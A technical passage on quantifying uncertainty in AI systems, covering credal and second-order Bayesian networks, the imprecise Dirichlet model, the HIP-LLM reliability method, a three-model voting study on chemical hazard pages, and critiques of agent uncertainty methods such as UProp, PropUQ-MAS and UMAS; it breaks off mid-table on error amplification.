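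Analysts can restore this epistemic uncertainty in two ways. In a second-order network, each table entry has its own probability distribution. In a credal network, the analyst gives only an interval or set that contains each entry.

### A distribution for each entry

The uncertain probability of a yes-or-no variable is usually represented by a beta distribution, which is easy to update with test counts. Suppose an analyst first regards every success rate as equally plausible, then sees the retriever succeed on 90 of 100 questions. The updated beta distribution has a mean of 89.2% and a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. Dirichlet distributions are used in the same way for variables with more than two outcomes.

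Now suppose the standard deviations are 3 points for the retriever's 90%, 2 for the writer's 95% on right passages and 5 for its 20% on wrong ones, and the three errors are independent. With the same weights of 0.75, 0.9 and 0.1 as before, the first-order rule gives the chance of a correct answer a standard deviation of

√((0.75 × 3)² + (0.9 × 2)² + (0.1 × 5)²) = 2.9 points.

Two standard deviations on either side of 87.5% give a range of about 82 to 93%.

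In a larger network, an analyst can draw a complete set of tables, solve the network with it, and repeat, as in the outer loop of nested sampling. *Second Order Probabilities for Uncertain and Conflicting Evidence* (2013) describes such a simulation, which works for a network of any shape. Methods that avoid sampling can be more restricted. *Uncertain Bayesian Networks* (2022) mentions one that is exact only for polytrees, which are graphs with at most one path between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows.

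The errors in different entries are independent only if the test records show the value of every variable. Suppose a tester logged whether each answer was correct but not whether the passage was right. An 87.5% success rate would fit either a 90% retriever with a 95% writer or a 95% retriever with a 91% writer. The tester could estimate the combined success rate quite well but would learn little about either component. An analyst who treated the errors in the two components' estimated rates as independent would overstate the uncertainty about the final answer. *Uncertain Bayesian Networks* tests ways to estimate correlations between such errors from incomplete records.

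### An interval for each entry

Sometimes nobody has enough information to choose a distribution. *30 Years of Credal Networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2021) gives the example of a 1951 United States intelligence report that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When asked for a number, the experts behind the report could say only that the probability was between 20% and 80%.

A credal network can use such a range directly. The lowest probability it allows for *X* = *x* is

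min Σ P(*x*₁ | parents of *X*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | parents of *X*ₙ).

The sum covers every outcome in which *X* = *x*, and the minimum covers every combination of table entries that the intervals allow. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the highest probability.

Suppose the intervals in the running example are 83 to 95% for the retriever, 90 to 98% for the writer on right passages and 10 to 30% on wrong ones. If two of the rates stay fixed, the chance of a correct answer changes in a straight line with the third, so its extremes occur when every rate is at one end of its interval. That leaves eight combinations to check. The lowest and highest results are

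0.83 × 0.90 + 0.17 × 0.10 = 76.4%,

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 94.6%.

This range is 18 points wide and the second-order range is 12, even though each interval spans about four of the standard deviations used in the second-order calculation. The credal calculation makes no assumption about how the errors in the three rates are related, so it allows all three to be at their worst together. If the errors are independent, this rarely happens, and a success rate as low as 76.4% would be nearly four standard deviations below the mean, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. If the three errors always rose and fell together, their effects would add up to a standard deviation of 4.55 points, and the second-order range would also be 18 points wide.

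Errors in the estimated rates are sometimes correlated. If the test questions were easier than the ones users ask, all three rates would probably be too high. This correlation matters more in long chains. If ten steps must all work, and each works 95 to 99% of the time, the credal range for the whole chain is 60 to 90%. If each rate is instead estimated at 97%, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the two-standard-deviation range for the chain is only 69 to 79%. But if all ten steps call the same model and share one unknown success rate, the wider range is correct.

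Intervals also make independence ambiguous. Mauá and colleagues work through a small network that can stand for two components, each outputting "yes" with a probability between 40% and 50%. Under strong independence, each component has a fixed probability in that range and the outputs are independent, so the two agree between 50% and 52% of the time. Epistemic irrelevance requires only that learning one output leaves the interval for the other unchanged. The second component's probability may still change within its interval depending on the first output, so the two could agree as little as 45.5% of the time. The calculations for the running example assume strong independence.

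### Intervals from test counts

Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, proposed a way to turn counts into intervals without choosing a single prior, the distribution an analyst starts from before seeing data. A Dirichlet prior acts like *s* imaginary observations divided among the possible outcomes. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model fixes *s* but allows every possible division. If an outcome occurred *n* times in *N* observations, the probability that it occurs next satisfies

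*n*/(*N* + *s*) ≤ P ≤ (*n* + *s*)/(*N* + *s*).

The lower limit gives none of the imaginary observations to that outcome, and the upper limit gives it all of them. With no data, the interval runs from 0 to 100%. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) reports that Walley recommends setting *s* no higher than 2.

Walley's main example is a bag of marbles of unknown colours. If one of the first six marbles drawn is red and *s* is 2, the probability that the next is red is between 12.5% and 37.5%. This interval is the same whether the analyst lists two colours, "red" and "other", or four, whereas a single prior with one imaginary marble per colour would give 25% with two colours and 20% with four.

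In a network, each row of a table uses only its own counts, as Rocchi, Stella and de Campos (2025) explain in *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks*. Rare situations have few counts and therefore get wide intervals. With *s* = 2, the retriever's 90 successes in 100 attempts give an interval of 88.2 to 90.2% for its probability of success. The writer answered correctly in two of the ten cases where it was given a wrong passage, so its interval for those cases is 16.7 to 33.3%.

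Both intervals are far narrower than the 95% confidence intervals for the same counts (83% to 94% and 6% to 51%). Walley's formula bounds the probability of the next outcome over a set of priors, but it does not account for random variation in the test sample. An operator who took 88.2% to 90.2% as the range for the retriever's true rate would be badly overconfident.

### The cost of exact credal inference

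Checking eight combinations is easy, but a network with 160 uncertain entries has 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸. Algorithms can avoid listing them all, but the problem remains harder than solving an ordinary Bayesian network because it requires searching for the worst set of tables. Testing each candidate set means solving a Bayesian network, which can itself take very long. Cozman and Mauá's *On the Complexity of Propositional and Relational Credal Networks* places ordinary Bayesian networks in the complexity class PP and credal networks under strong independence in the higher class NP^PP.

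Mauá and colleagues show how the difficulty depends on the network's shape and on how independence is defined. In the table, "fast" means the time grows no faster than a power of the network's size, and "hard" means no known method is fast in the worst case.

| Shape of the credal network | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of hidden states, each with one observation, when the question concerns the latest state | fast | fast |
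| Tree (at most one parent per variable) | hard | fast |
| Polytree | hard | hard |
| Several paths between some variables | harder still | harder still |

Ordinary Bayesian networks are fast to solve in the first three cases. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) points out a useful exception for credal networks. If every variable has only two values and the network is a polytree, fast exact algorithms exist even under strong independence. A chain of components that each succeed or fail meets both conditions. If the checker reads the passage, an arrow from the retriever to the checker would create a second path and remove the guarantee. A network this small would still be easy to solve by trying every combination, but a system with dozens of shared causes might not be.

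### HIP-LLM, a method for single models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a method that combines distributions and intervals. It calculates the lowest and highest failure probabilities that the evidence and stated assumptions allow, which together form a reliability envelope.

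An assessor first divides a model's tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. Each subdomain has its own success rate θ, which follows a beta distribution shared by the whole domain:

θ ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν).

Here μ is the domain's average success rate and ν measures how tightly the subdomains cluster around it. Both are unknown, so each has a prior with two settings. The assessor gives a range for each setting instead of one value, and the method uses the test results to update the priors for many combinations of values from these ranges. It then weights the subdomains by their share of expected use, called the operational profile, and records the lowest and highest results.

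Because the subdomains share μ and ν, evidence from one affects the estimates for the others. The estimate for a subdomain with few tests depends partly on the others' results, while the estimate for one with thousands depends mostly on its own.

The paper illustrates a set of priors with a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. A single prior, Beta(2, 2), gives an average of 36% for the probability of heads. The set contains every Beta(α, β) with α and β between 1 and 3. The paper gives a range of 31 to 38% for the average across this set, but the correct range is 29 to 43%, because the lowest average comes from α = 1 and β = 3 and the highest from α = 3 and β = 1.

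The operational profile can matter more than the priors. In the paper's accuracy table, GPT-4o answers 91% of questions correctly on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only 55% on RACE-H, a set of school reading exams. Raising the share of RACE-H questions in its reasoning tasks from 10% to 90% would lower its success rate from 87% to 59%. The same change would lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate only from 89% to 85%.

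Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also tested HIP-LLM on simulated data with a true success rate of 58.6%. With small samples and the correct profile, the medians across the set of priors ran from 57.4% to 58.2%, and the widest 90% range, 54.5% to 61.0%, contained the true rate. The large-sample results for the correct profile must contain an error, because the reported medians of 57.8% to 58.0% fall outside the reported 90% range of 58.3% to 60.2%. The large-sample results therefore don't show whether HIP-LLM is more accurate than simpler methods.

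HIP-LLM assumes that tasks are independent and that each starts in a fresh session. The paper excludes agent workflows, in which one task's outcome can affect the next through memory or tools.

### A vote among three chemical-hazard readers

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends HIP-LLM to a system of several models. It computes an envelope for each model and passes the envelopes through a Bayesian network that represents how the system fails. It treats one complete input to the system as a task, which partly avoids HIP-LLM's restriction to independent tasks.

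Tunctürk and colleagues' pipeline looks up the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency lists for a substance. One agent finds the agency's web page, another captures it as images, and a third reads the statements from the images. The team tested only the third agent, on saved pages, so the results don't include errors in finding or capturing a page.

They built a version of the reader on each of three models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that users can run themselves. Each version read the pages for nine substances ten times. Three of the 270 calls failed because of server errors, leaving 267. An output counted as correct only if its set of hazard codes matched the agency's record exactly. Two of the substances had a single hazard statement, and the other seven had more. The team assumed that single-statement substances would make up 20% of use.

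In the redundant version, all three models read the same page and a voter keeps each code that a majority report. The voter is a component that can itself fail, so the system's failure probability is

θ_sys = θ_V + (1 − θ_V)Φ,

where θ_V is the voter's failure probability and Φ is the probability that at least two models fail. However many models an engineer adds, the system can't fail less often than the voter does. The main calculation sets θ_V at 0.1%, an assumed value.

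The table gives two sets of envelopes, the first computed with each call as a separate piece of evidence and the second with each substance counted once.

| | Failed calls | Failure envelope, calls counted | Failed substances | Failure envelope, substances counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% | 0 of 9 | 0.4–33.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% | 1 of 9 | 11.9–41.8% |
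| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% | 3 of 9 | 32.7–56.4% |
| Vote, propagated | – | 3.6–6.2% | – | 4.8–40.7% |
| Vote, measured | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% | 0 of 9 | 0.4–32.2% |

The propagated envelope is calculated from the three models' separate results, assuming independent failures, while the measured envelope comes directly from the votes. When calls are counted, the two overlap, with the measured one lower. Both use the same runs, so their agreement is a check on consistency rather than a successful prediction. In the last row, a substance counts as failed only if most of its votes failed. If a single failed vote is enough, one substance fails and the envelope becomes 11.6 to 40.1%.

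When calls are counted, voting looks much safer than using Qwen or Gemini alone, but no better than using GPT-5-mini. In the network, most of the vote's failures come from the two weaker models failing together and outvoting the best one. If failures were independent, this would happen 4.3 to 5.6% of the time on substances with several statements. If the voter failed on 5% of inputs instead of 0.1%, the propagated envelope would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, and voting would lose most of its advantage over Gemini.

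The study can't determine whether GPT-5-mini or the propagated vote is more reliable. If each reading counts as a separate test, their envelopes barely touch, at about 3.6%, which might suggest that voting is worse. But ten readings of one page aren't independent. Qwen's 30 failures came from three substances on which it failed every time. The unit of counting matters for GPT-5-mini because ninety independent successes in a row would rule out a failure rate above 3.3% with 95% confidence, while nine would rule out only rates above 28%. If each substance counts as one test, the envelopes for GPT-5-mini and the vote overlap almost completely.

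Even the envelopes based on calls understate the uncertainty because, as Tunctürk and colleagues state, they include only the uncertainty from the choice of prior. Gemini failed on 7 of 69 calls for substances with several statements. The envelope for this failure rate is 10.2 to 12.9%, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval would run from 5% to 20%, even if the calls were independent.

The study provides little evidence about whether the models fail together. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, both would fail on a substance with several statements in about three runs, and this never happened. But Gemini's failures all came from one substance and Qwen's from three others. If the failing substances were chosen at random from the seven, the two models would have no failing substance in common 57% of the time.

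Tunctürk and colleagues also let shared failures vary with a beta-factor model, which raised the upper limit only from 6.2% to 7.2%. Their model applies the shared fraction to the best model's failures, which are rare, so it can't represent a cause that affects only the two weaker models. If Qwen failed whenever Gemini did, the vote's failure rate in the network for substances with several statements would be 10% or more, about twice the propagated figure.

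The network leaves out the path that led to the only failed vote. A Gemini call was lost, so the vote required the other two models to agree, but one of them had omitted a code. Putting distributions or intervals on the table entries cannot make up for a missing path to failure.

### Wide intervals and the choice of priors

Critics can object that credal intervals are often too wide to guide a decision. The substance-level envelope for the vote, 4.8 to 40.7%, could describe either a system many teams would accept or one nearly all would reject. Rocchi and colleagues acknowledge that broad bounds can amount to "I don't know".

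The limits also depend on the set of priors. If a model succeeds on all 20 tests, the imprecise Dirichlet model's upper limit for its failure probability is 4.8% with *s* = 1, 9.1% with *s* = 2 and 33% with *s* = 10. GPT-5-mini never failed on the single-statement substances, so the roughly 1.5 points they contribute to the 3.6 points in its upper limit come from the chosen priors.

Specifying the intended set of priors is also hard. The HIP-LLM paper gives an example of an assessor who expects a success rate between 80% and 90%, and translates this into ranges of 8 to 18 and 2 to 4 for the prior's two parameters. But those ranges also allow an expected rate of 67%, when the first parameter is 8 and the second is 4.

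Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005) proved in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* that the imprecise Dirichlet model's interval stays at 0 to 100%, no matter how much data arrives, if the person recording outcomes might mistake any outcome for any other, however rarely. The model's set of priors includes, for example, some that give almost all their probability to the retriever always failing, and under those priors every recorded success is probably a recording error. Since human graders and model judges both make mistakes, the result applies to most tests of AI systems.

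A tiny part of the set of priors causes the problem. In one of their examples, with 35 observations and a 20% chance of error, the estimate is about 34% under nearly all the priors and reaches 100% only when the prior puts more than 99.999% of its weight on one outcome. HIP-LLM's limited ranges exclude such priors, but the assessor then has to defend the ranges and can no longer claim to have started from complete ignorance.

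*Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) raises the further objection that lower and upper probabilities have no automatic connection to real frequencies. Without an extra condition, nothing guarantees that intervals like 76.4 to 94.6% contain the true rate in any particular share of cases.

Defenders reply that reporting a single number hides the same ignorance. *Second Order Probabilities for Uncertain and Conflicting Evidence* warns that point estimates may lead people to make risky decisions because they don't show how much the estimates could vary. The choice of a single prior also affects the answer, and nobody can see by how much without trying another prior.

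The reply is persuasive when we compare a decision's threshold with the whole interval. Suppose the checker in the running example accepts 90 to 98% of correct answers and 10 to 30% of wrong ones, and the other rates have the intervals given earlier. Then between 0.6% and 9.3% of accepted answers are wrong. With the earlier losses of 10 units for a wrong answer and 1 for a referral, the operator should show accepted answers whenever fewer than 10% are wrong. The whole interval is below that threshold, so the operator should show them wherever in the interval the true rate lies.

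If a wrong answer means a loss of 50 units, the threshold is 2%, which lies inside the interval. The original rates gave 2.9%, and an operator who saw only that number would refer every question without knowing that other plausible rates could reverse the decision. The interval doesn't settle whether to refer, but it can help the operator decide what to test next. Learning that the retriever's rate was exactly 90% would halve the range for a correct answer, from 18 points to 9, while learning that the writer's rate on wrong passages was exactly 20% would reduce it only to 16.

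## Uncertainty in chains and teams of language-model agents

The networks in the last two sections need a probability for each state a component can be in. A language-model agent outputs text, and no table can list every message it might write. Engineers therefore judge how far to trust a message by using proxies, which do not measure whether the text is true. One proxy is the probability the model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) it wrote. Another is how much the outputs disagree when the model repeats the same step several times.

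Token probability depends on wording. Suppose a model answers a question ten times and writes "Paris" four times, "It is Paris" three times and "The capital is Paris" three times. The entropy of these wordings is 1.57 bits, even though all the answers agree. Semantic entropy, a common measure of disagreement, groups the answers by meaning first, so here it is zero. It would also be zero if the model named the same wrong city ten times.

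Text also hides the uncertainty of earlier steps. A writer that copies a price from last year's list, as in the earlier example, may give every token a probability of 99% because the price is easy to copy, whether or not it is still correct. Unless an engineer attaches the retriever's score to the message, the next agent receives only the sentence and treats the price as a fact. A model may also make more mistakes after reading its own earlier ones.

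### What changes when a signal crosses an interface

In their survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose tracking an uncertainty signal and recording, for each use, what it is about, what decision it serves, where it is available, whose uncertainty it expresses and who acts on it. Any of these can change when the signal moves to another component, even if the number stays the same.

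One example is an assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. An employee asks whether she can approve a laptop-purchase exception for a contractor under the travel budget policy. The search finds rules for employees but little about contractors. As the model drafts an answer, it produces a confidence score, which then passes through several later stages.

| Where the score is | Form | What it is about | Who uses it, and for what |
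|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | internal confidence | the draft | the model, to control its own drafting |
| In the software around the model | a score for the draft | the draft | the software, to continue, abstain or call a human reviewer |
| On the employee's screen | a warning or a qualified answer | the answer | the employee, to decide how far to rely on it |
| In the audit log | a recorded confidence level | the answer, and over many runs the safety of the whole service | an auditor, to review how the service operates |

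When the score leaves the model, Xia and colleagues count a change in where it is available and a change in who uses it. Their notation also changes the form of the score, which can lose information. Suppose the scores are well calibrated and the software passes every draft that scores above 70%. Half of the passing drafts score 75% and half score 95%. If the log records only "passed", an auditor can't tell the two groups apart. Rechecking 100 passing drafts at random would turn up 15 errors on average, compared with 25 if all 100 came from the lower-scoring group.

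A change in what the score measures can do more harm. The model may assign a 95% probability to its draft agreeing with the passages it received, while the employee takes the answer as 95% likely to be correct. If the passages contain enough to answer such questions only 60% of the time, and the draft is wrong whenever they don't, the answer is correct 57% of the time. The software measured how well the passages covered the question, but used that measurement only to decide whether to search again. Xia and colleagues point out that human oversight can't restore a signal lost between two technical components. Their framework helps engineers find such losses, but doesn't include a rule for calculating the combined uncertainty.

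### UProp and the uncertainty of one agent's decisions

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, do offer a calculation, for a single agent that makes a series of decisions. They divide the uncertainty about the decision *Y*ₜ at step *t* into two parts:

H(*Y*ₜ) = H(*Y*ₜ | *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₜ₋₁) + I(*Y*ₜ; *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₜ₋₁).

The middle term is the intrinsic uncertainty, which would remain even if the earlier decisions were known. The last term is the mutual information between this decision and the earlier ones. Duan and colleagues call it extrinsic and treat it as inherited. If an agent flips a fair coin at step one and copies the result at step two, its second decision has one bit of uncertainty, all of it inherited.

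Calculating the inherited part exactly would mean exploring every possible history. With ten options at each of five steps, there are 100,000. UProp explores far fewer:

1. Sample several possible decisions for the first step.
2. Choose one of them at random, in proportion to its probability, and carry it out.
3. Sample several decisions for the next step, given that choice, and continue in the same way until the agent gives its final answer.
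4. Repeat the whole run several times and average the results.

With ten samples per step, a five-step run needs only 50 samples. Any existing measure for single answers, such as semantic entropy, can estimate the intrinsic part from the spread of the samples at a step. For the inherited part, UProp measures how far the other samples at an earlier step lie from the one the agent carried out. If they are all close to it, later steps inherit little uncertainty.

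This shortcut assumes that similar decisions lead to similar next steps. UProp requires the distribution that the later step would have had after a different earlier decision. It approximates this by multiplying the later step's actual distribution by a weight for the similarity of the earlier decisions. That distribution then cancels out of the formula, leaving only the weight. UProp therefore gives the same inherited uncertainty whether the later step copies the earlier decision or is independent of it. If the earlier decision were a fair coin flip, the true mutual information would be one bit in the first case and zero in the second.

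Duan and colleagues tested UProp on operating-system tasks from AgentBench and on two sets of multi-step questions, HotpotQA and StrategyQA, for which the models had access to Wikipedia. The models included GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3. For comparison, they took uncertainty measures designed for single answers and combined them across steps in several ways. UProp improved AUROC by 2.3 to 11%. AUROC depends only on how well the scores rank wrong answers above right ones, not on the size of the scores.

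### Does UProp count shared uncertainty twice?

Duan and colleagues score a whole run by adding the intrinsic and inherited parts of every step's uncertainty. In the coin example, one flip determines both decisions, so their joint entropy is 1 bit. The sum, however, is 2 bits, one from the flip and one from the copy. If a third step copied the result again, the sum would be 3 bits and the joint entropy would still be 1. Duan and colleagues state as a theorem that their total converges to the joint entropy as the number of runs grows. That can't be right in general, because in the two-step example the total is 2 bits on every run, while the joint entropy is 1.

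The sum counts shared uncertainty twice, but this can improve the ranking by giving extra weight to uncertainty that affects later steps. Suppose one agent flips a coin between two answers and another flips a coin between two equivalent search terms. Both runs have a joint entropy of 1 bit, but only the first can end in a wrong answer. Adding the mutual information gives 2 bits for the first and 1 for the second, so the run that can go wrong scores higher. UProp's estimate can't provide this benefit reliably, because it doesn't measure whether the later step depends on the earlier one.

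The same sum can also rank runs in the wrong order. An agent that must win two independent coin flips is wrong 75% of the time and scores 2 bits, while an agent that flips once and copies the result twice is wrong 50% of the time but scores 3 bits.

The published method adds a correction so that long runs don't score higher merely for being long. If *u*ₜ is the intrinsic part of step *t* and *e*ₜ the inherited part, the score for a run is

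Σ(*u*ₜ + *e*ₜ) / Σ(1 + *e*ₜ/*u*ₜ) = Σ*w*ₜ*u*ₜ / Σ*w*ₜ, where *w*ₜ = 1 + *e*ₜ/*u*ₜ.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the intrinsic parts, so extra copies no longer push the score above the largest of them. But a step gets the most weight when its intrinsic part is small compared with what it inherits, which can lower the average sharply. Suppose the second step copies the coin almost perfectly, with an intrinsic part of 0.01 bits and an inherited part of 0.99 bits. The score is then 2/101, or about 0.02 bits. A run with two unrelated decisions of 0.1 bits each scores 0.1 bits, five times as high, although its joint entropy is only about a fifth as large.

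These examples use exact values where UProp would use estimates, and real runs may rarely look like them. The AUROC gains show that the score ranked answers better than its competitors on those benchmarks, but not that it measures the entropy of a run.

### Learned weights for each step

*SAUP* (2024) also combines the uncertainty of individual steps with unequal weights, but learns the weights from data. It predicts each step's weight with a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a sequence of observations. Suppose an agent's three steps have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. Their plain average is 0.3. If the model inferred that the agent had strayed from its task at the second step and tripled that step's weight, the weighted average would be 0.46.

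The method needs runs where people have labelled the agent's situation at each step. *SAUP* acknowledges that this labelling is slow and costly, that the labels may not carry over to very complex tasks, and that errors in the uncertainty estimates for single steps reduce the benefit. Duan and colleagues object that the method needs correct labels from the same domain as the test. An operator with such labels could also fit a baseline that uses only the step number, as in the household tasks described earlier. The learned weights should at least beat that baseline.

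### PropUQ-MAS on graphs of agents

In a team, an agent may read messages from several others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, draw each message as a node in a graph, with arrows from the messages its author had read. When agents exchange several rounds of messages, each new message becomes a new node, so the arrows always point forward in time. The method then calculates the probability *r* that each message is wrong:

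*r* = 1 − (1 − *u*) × Π(1 − αₚ*r*ₚ).

Here *u* is the probability that the agent makes its own mistake, *r*ₚ is the probability that an earlier message *p* is wrong, and αₚ is the probability that the agent accepts *p* if *p* is wrong. The product covers every message the agent read. This is the noisy-OR gate used in Bayesian networks, with the agent's own mistakes as the leak.

An agent can't know α while it is working, because it doesn't know which messages are wrong. Liu and colleagues instead ask it how far it accepted each message and use that report. But an agent's acceptance rate for all messages can differ greatly from its rate for wrong ones. In the running example, the writer is wrong on 12.5% of questions, and the checker accepts 86% of all answers but only 20% of wrong ones. An analyst who used 86% for α would calculate that wrong answers get through on 10.7% of questions, when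 the true figure is 2.5%. Self-reports would avoid this error only if agents reported much lower acceptance for wrong messages than for right ones.

The formula also treats errors in different messages as independent. Suppose each of four agents starts with an independent 10% chance of error. In each later round, every agent reads all four previous answers, adopts any error it finds and makes no new mistakes. After one exchange, each agent has a 34% chance of being wrong, which matches the formula. Further exchanges don't change this probability, because all the agents already share the same errors. But the formula gives 81% after the second exchange, because it counts the same errors again along several paths. Unrolling the conversation into a graph without cycles doesn't remove this dependence.

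Liu and colleagues tested teams of four agents on school mathematics, medical questions and programming. They estimated *u* from token probabilities or by asking the model for its confidence. For each arrangement, the table shows the average of 18 published AUROC figures, which cover three models, three datasets and both ways of estimating *u*.

| Arrangement of agents | *u* alone | With propagation |
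|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Hierarchical | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Decentralised | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Propagation improved the ranking in 52 of these 54 comparisons, but the gains were modest. With a score of 0.66, a right answer is still rated more uncertain than a wrong one in about a third of pairs. Liu and colleagues also report an average relative gain of 48% in the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how quickly accuracy rises as an operator discards the most uncertain answers. Relative gains mean little when the starting value is near zero, as in one case where the ratio rose from 0.005 to 0.102.

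*PropUQ-MAS* defines *r* as a probability of error, but both of these measures depend only on the order of the scores. Halving every *r* would leave the results unchanged, so the experiments don't test whether 30% of messages with an *r* of 30% are wrong.

### UMAS and confidence over several rounds

Agents in a debate revise their answers after reading one another's. *UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) scores such a debate from a single run, without extra calls to the model. It starts with the log probability of each complete answer, which is negative and closer to zero when the model is more confident. When an agent revises its answer, UMAS mixes the agent's previous score with the log probability of the new answer. The new answer gets more weight if the agents whose answers it was based on were more confident than the reviser had been.

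Suppose an agent's previous score is −20 and its revised answer has a log probability of −12. If it read one other answer with a score of −10, the revised answer gets a weight of 0.62, and the agent's new score is −15.0. If the other answer had scored −40, the weight would be 0.27 and the new score −17.8. Li and colleagues describe weights near 1 for highly credible peers, but under their formula the weight can't exceed 0.73. The run's score is the negative of the average score over all agents and rounds.

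A log probability of −15 means that the chance of producing exactly that wording was about one in three million. This has no direct connection with the chance that the answer is correct. Li and colleagues call peer credibility a heuristic signal, not a detector of truth. If every agent confidently repeats the same mistake, UMAS will count their agreement in favor of the revisions.

The UMAS experiments tested GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout on five benchmarks, using either a standard debate or DyLAN, a system that changes the team's members as it works. The table gives average AUROC over the ten combinations of benchmark and team.

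| Score | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing measure, on average | 0.630 | 0.649 |
| Average log probability over the whole run | 0.703 | 0.715 |
| UMAS, with weights for peers | 0.749 | 0.740 |

Li and colleagues report an average gain of 10.5 points, which is the gap between the first and last rows. About two thirds of it comes from averaging over all the answers in the run instead of scoring only the last one, and the rest comes from the weights for peers. The average gain is 6.5 points against whichever existing measure did best on each task, and UMAS did worse than that measure in three of the 20 cases. That comparison is harsh because an operator wouldn't know in advance which measure would do best.

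Answer length may explain part of the result, because an answer's log probability falls as it gets longer, and agents may write longer answers to questions they find hard. Perplexity, which corrects for length, had a lower average AUROC than uncorrected log probability with both models. None of the eight existing measures in the comparison was length alone, so the experiment can't show how much UMAS improves on a word count.

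### Rankings and probabilities of failure

None of these methods has been shown to produce a probability of failure that an operator could use directly.

| Method | What it needs | What its score is |
|---|---|---|
| UProp | several samples at every step, with their probabilities | a weighted average of entropies |
| SAUP | uncertainty at each step, and labelled runs to learn from | a weighted combination of step uncertainties |
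| PropUQ-MAS | one run, with an uncertainty and reported acceptances for each message | a probability of error in theory, tested only as a ranking |
| UMAS | one run, with token probabilities | an average log probability |

Ranking answers by uncertainty is enough for an operator who can check only a fixed share of them. Suppose 12.5% of answers are wrong and a person checks a fifth of all answers. A random fifth would include 20% of the wrong answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, the most uncertain fifth would include about 34% of the wrong answers at an AUROC of 0.64, and about 48% at 0.745, which is roughly the average for UMAS.

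To show only answers whose chance of being wrong is below 10%, an operator first has to calibrate the scores on questions with known answers, because a ranking doesn't give that probability. The word probabilities in the insurance workflow also needed calibration. If the score changes during a run, the operator has to calibrate it at each step.

### How small changes spread or switch the path

*QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) compares pairs of runs to find which component makes a pipeline unstable, rather than which answers to distrust. It records every component's output and measures how much each output differs between the two runs. For text, the difference depends on how far apart the meanings are according to an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. For labels, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't.

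The sensitivity of a link between two components is the average of

(change in the later output) / (change in the earlier output).

This sensitivity resembles the slope in the first-order rule for numerical chains. Changes grow if it is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1, and multiplying the sensitivities along a path gives an estimate for the whole path. A second measure, occurrence-lift, is the probability that the later output changes when the earlier one does, minus the probability that it changes when the earlier one doesn't.

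Nilayam and Nayak applied these measures to two commercial conversation systems and a public question-answering pipeline, using more than 8,200 recorded runs. In one commercial system, the link from the component that rewrites the user's question to the search stage had a sensitivity of 1.13 and an occurrence-lift of 0.99. Almost any change in the question changed the search results, but the change in the results was on average only slightly larger than the change in the question. In the other system, some links magnified changes by up to nine times, while the link after the component that reorders search results shrank them to about a third of their size.

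The averages combine two kinds of behaviour. On the first system's two amplifying links, 52 to 65% of the pairs had a ratio below 1, but 12 to 23% had a ratio above 1.5, and some reached about 7. One cause of the high ratios was a single-word change in the question that made the search return different documents. A similar jump made the tangent-line method fail on the braking rule. Multiplying average sensitivities along a path wouldn't show this spread, and Nilayam and Nayak advise looking at the whole distribution.

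A change can also send the pipeline down a different path, for instance by skipping the search or adding another round of planning. QUIVER's bifurcation threshold for a component is the smallest change in its output that changes the path. To find thresholds, Nilayam and Nayak altered outputs in 3,183 pairs of runs. They replaced the rewriter's instructions, flipped labels, and forced a component to report that it already had enough information, which removed the search stage. They say that ordinary runs can be used to predict which components are likely to switch the path, but that deliberate changes also reveal risks that seldom arise in normal use. A measured threshold is only an upper limit on the true one, because further tests may find a smaller change with the same effect.

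The sensitivities depend on how the engineer measures differences. If a change of 0.05 in a text's meaning flips a label, and the flip counts as a change of 1, the sensitivity is 20, even though the flip may not matter to the user. QUIVER measures change, not error, so correcting a wrong message counts as much as making a right one wrong. QUIVER's results can show an engineer where to test, but a sensitivity of 9 doesn't mean that errors become nine times as likely.

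### The claim of 17-fold error amplification

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while agents with a central coordinator amplify them 4.4 times. Both figures are widely repeated and easy to misread in the same way. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) defines error amplification as a team's probability of failure divided by a single agent's, and cites the two figures as measurements of this ratio.

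The published amplification factors can't be ratios of failure rates. The study covers 260 combinations of model, task and architecture across six benchmarks, and a single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so a factor of seventeen would mean a failure rate of over 900%. The table compares the published factors with failure ratios calculated from the study's success rates.

| Architecture | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent | Published error amplification |
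|---|---|---|---|
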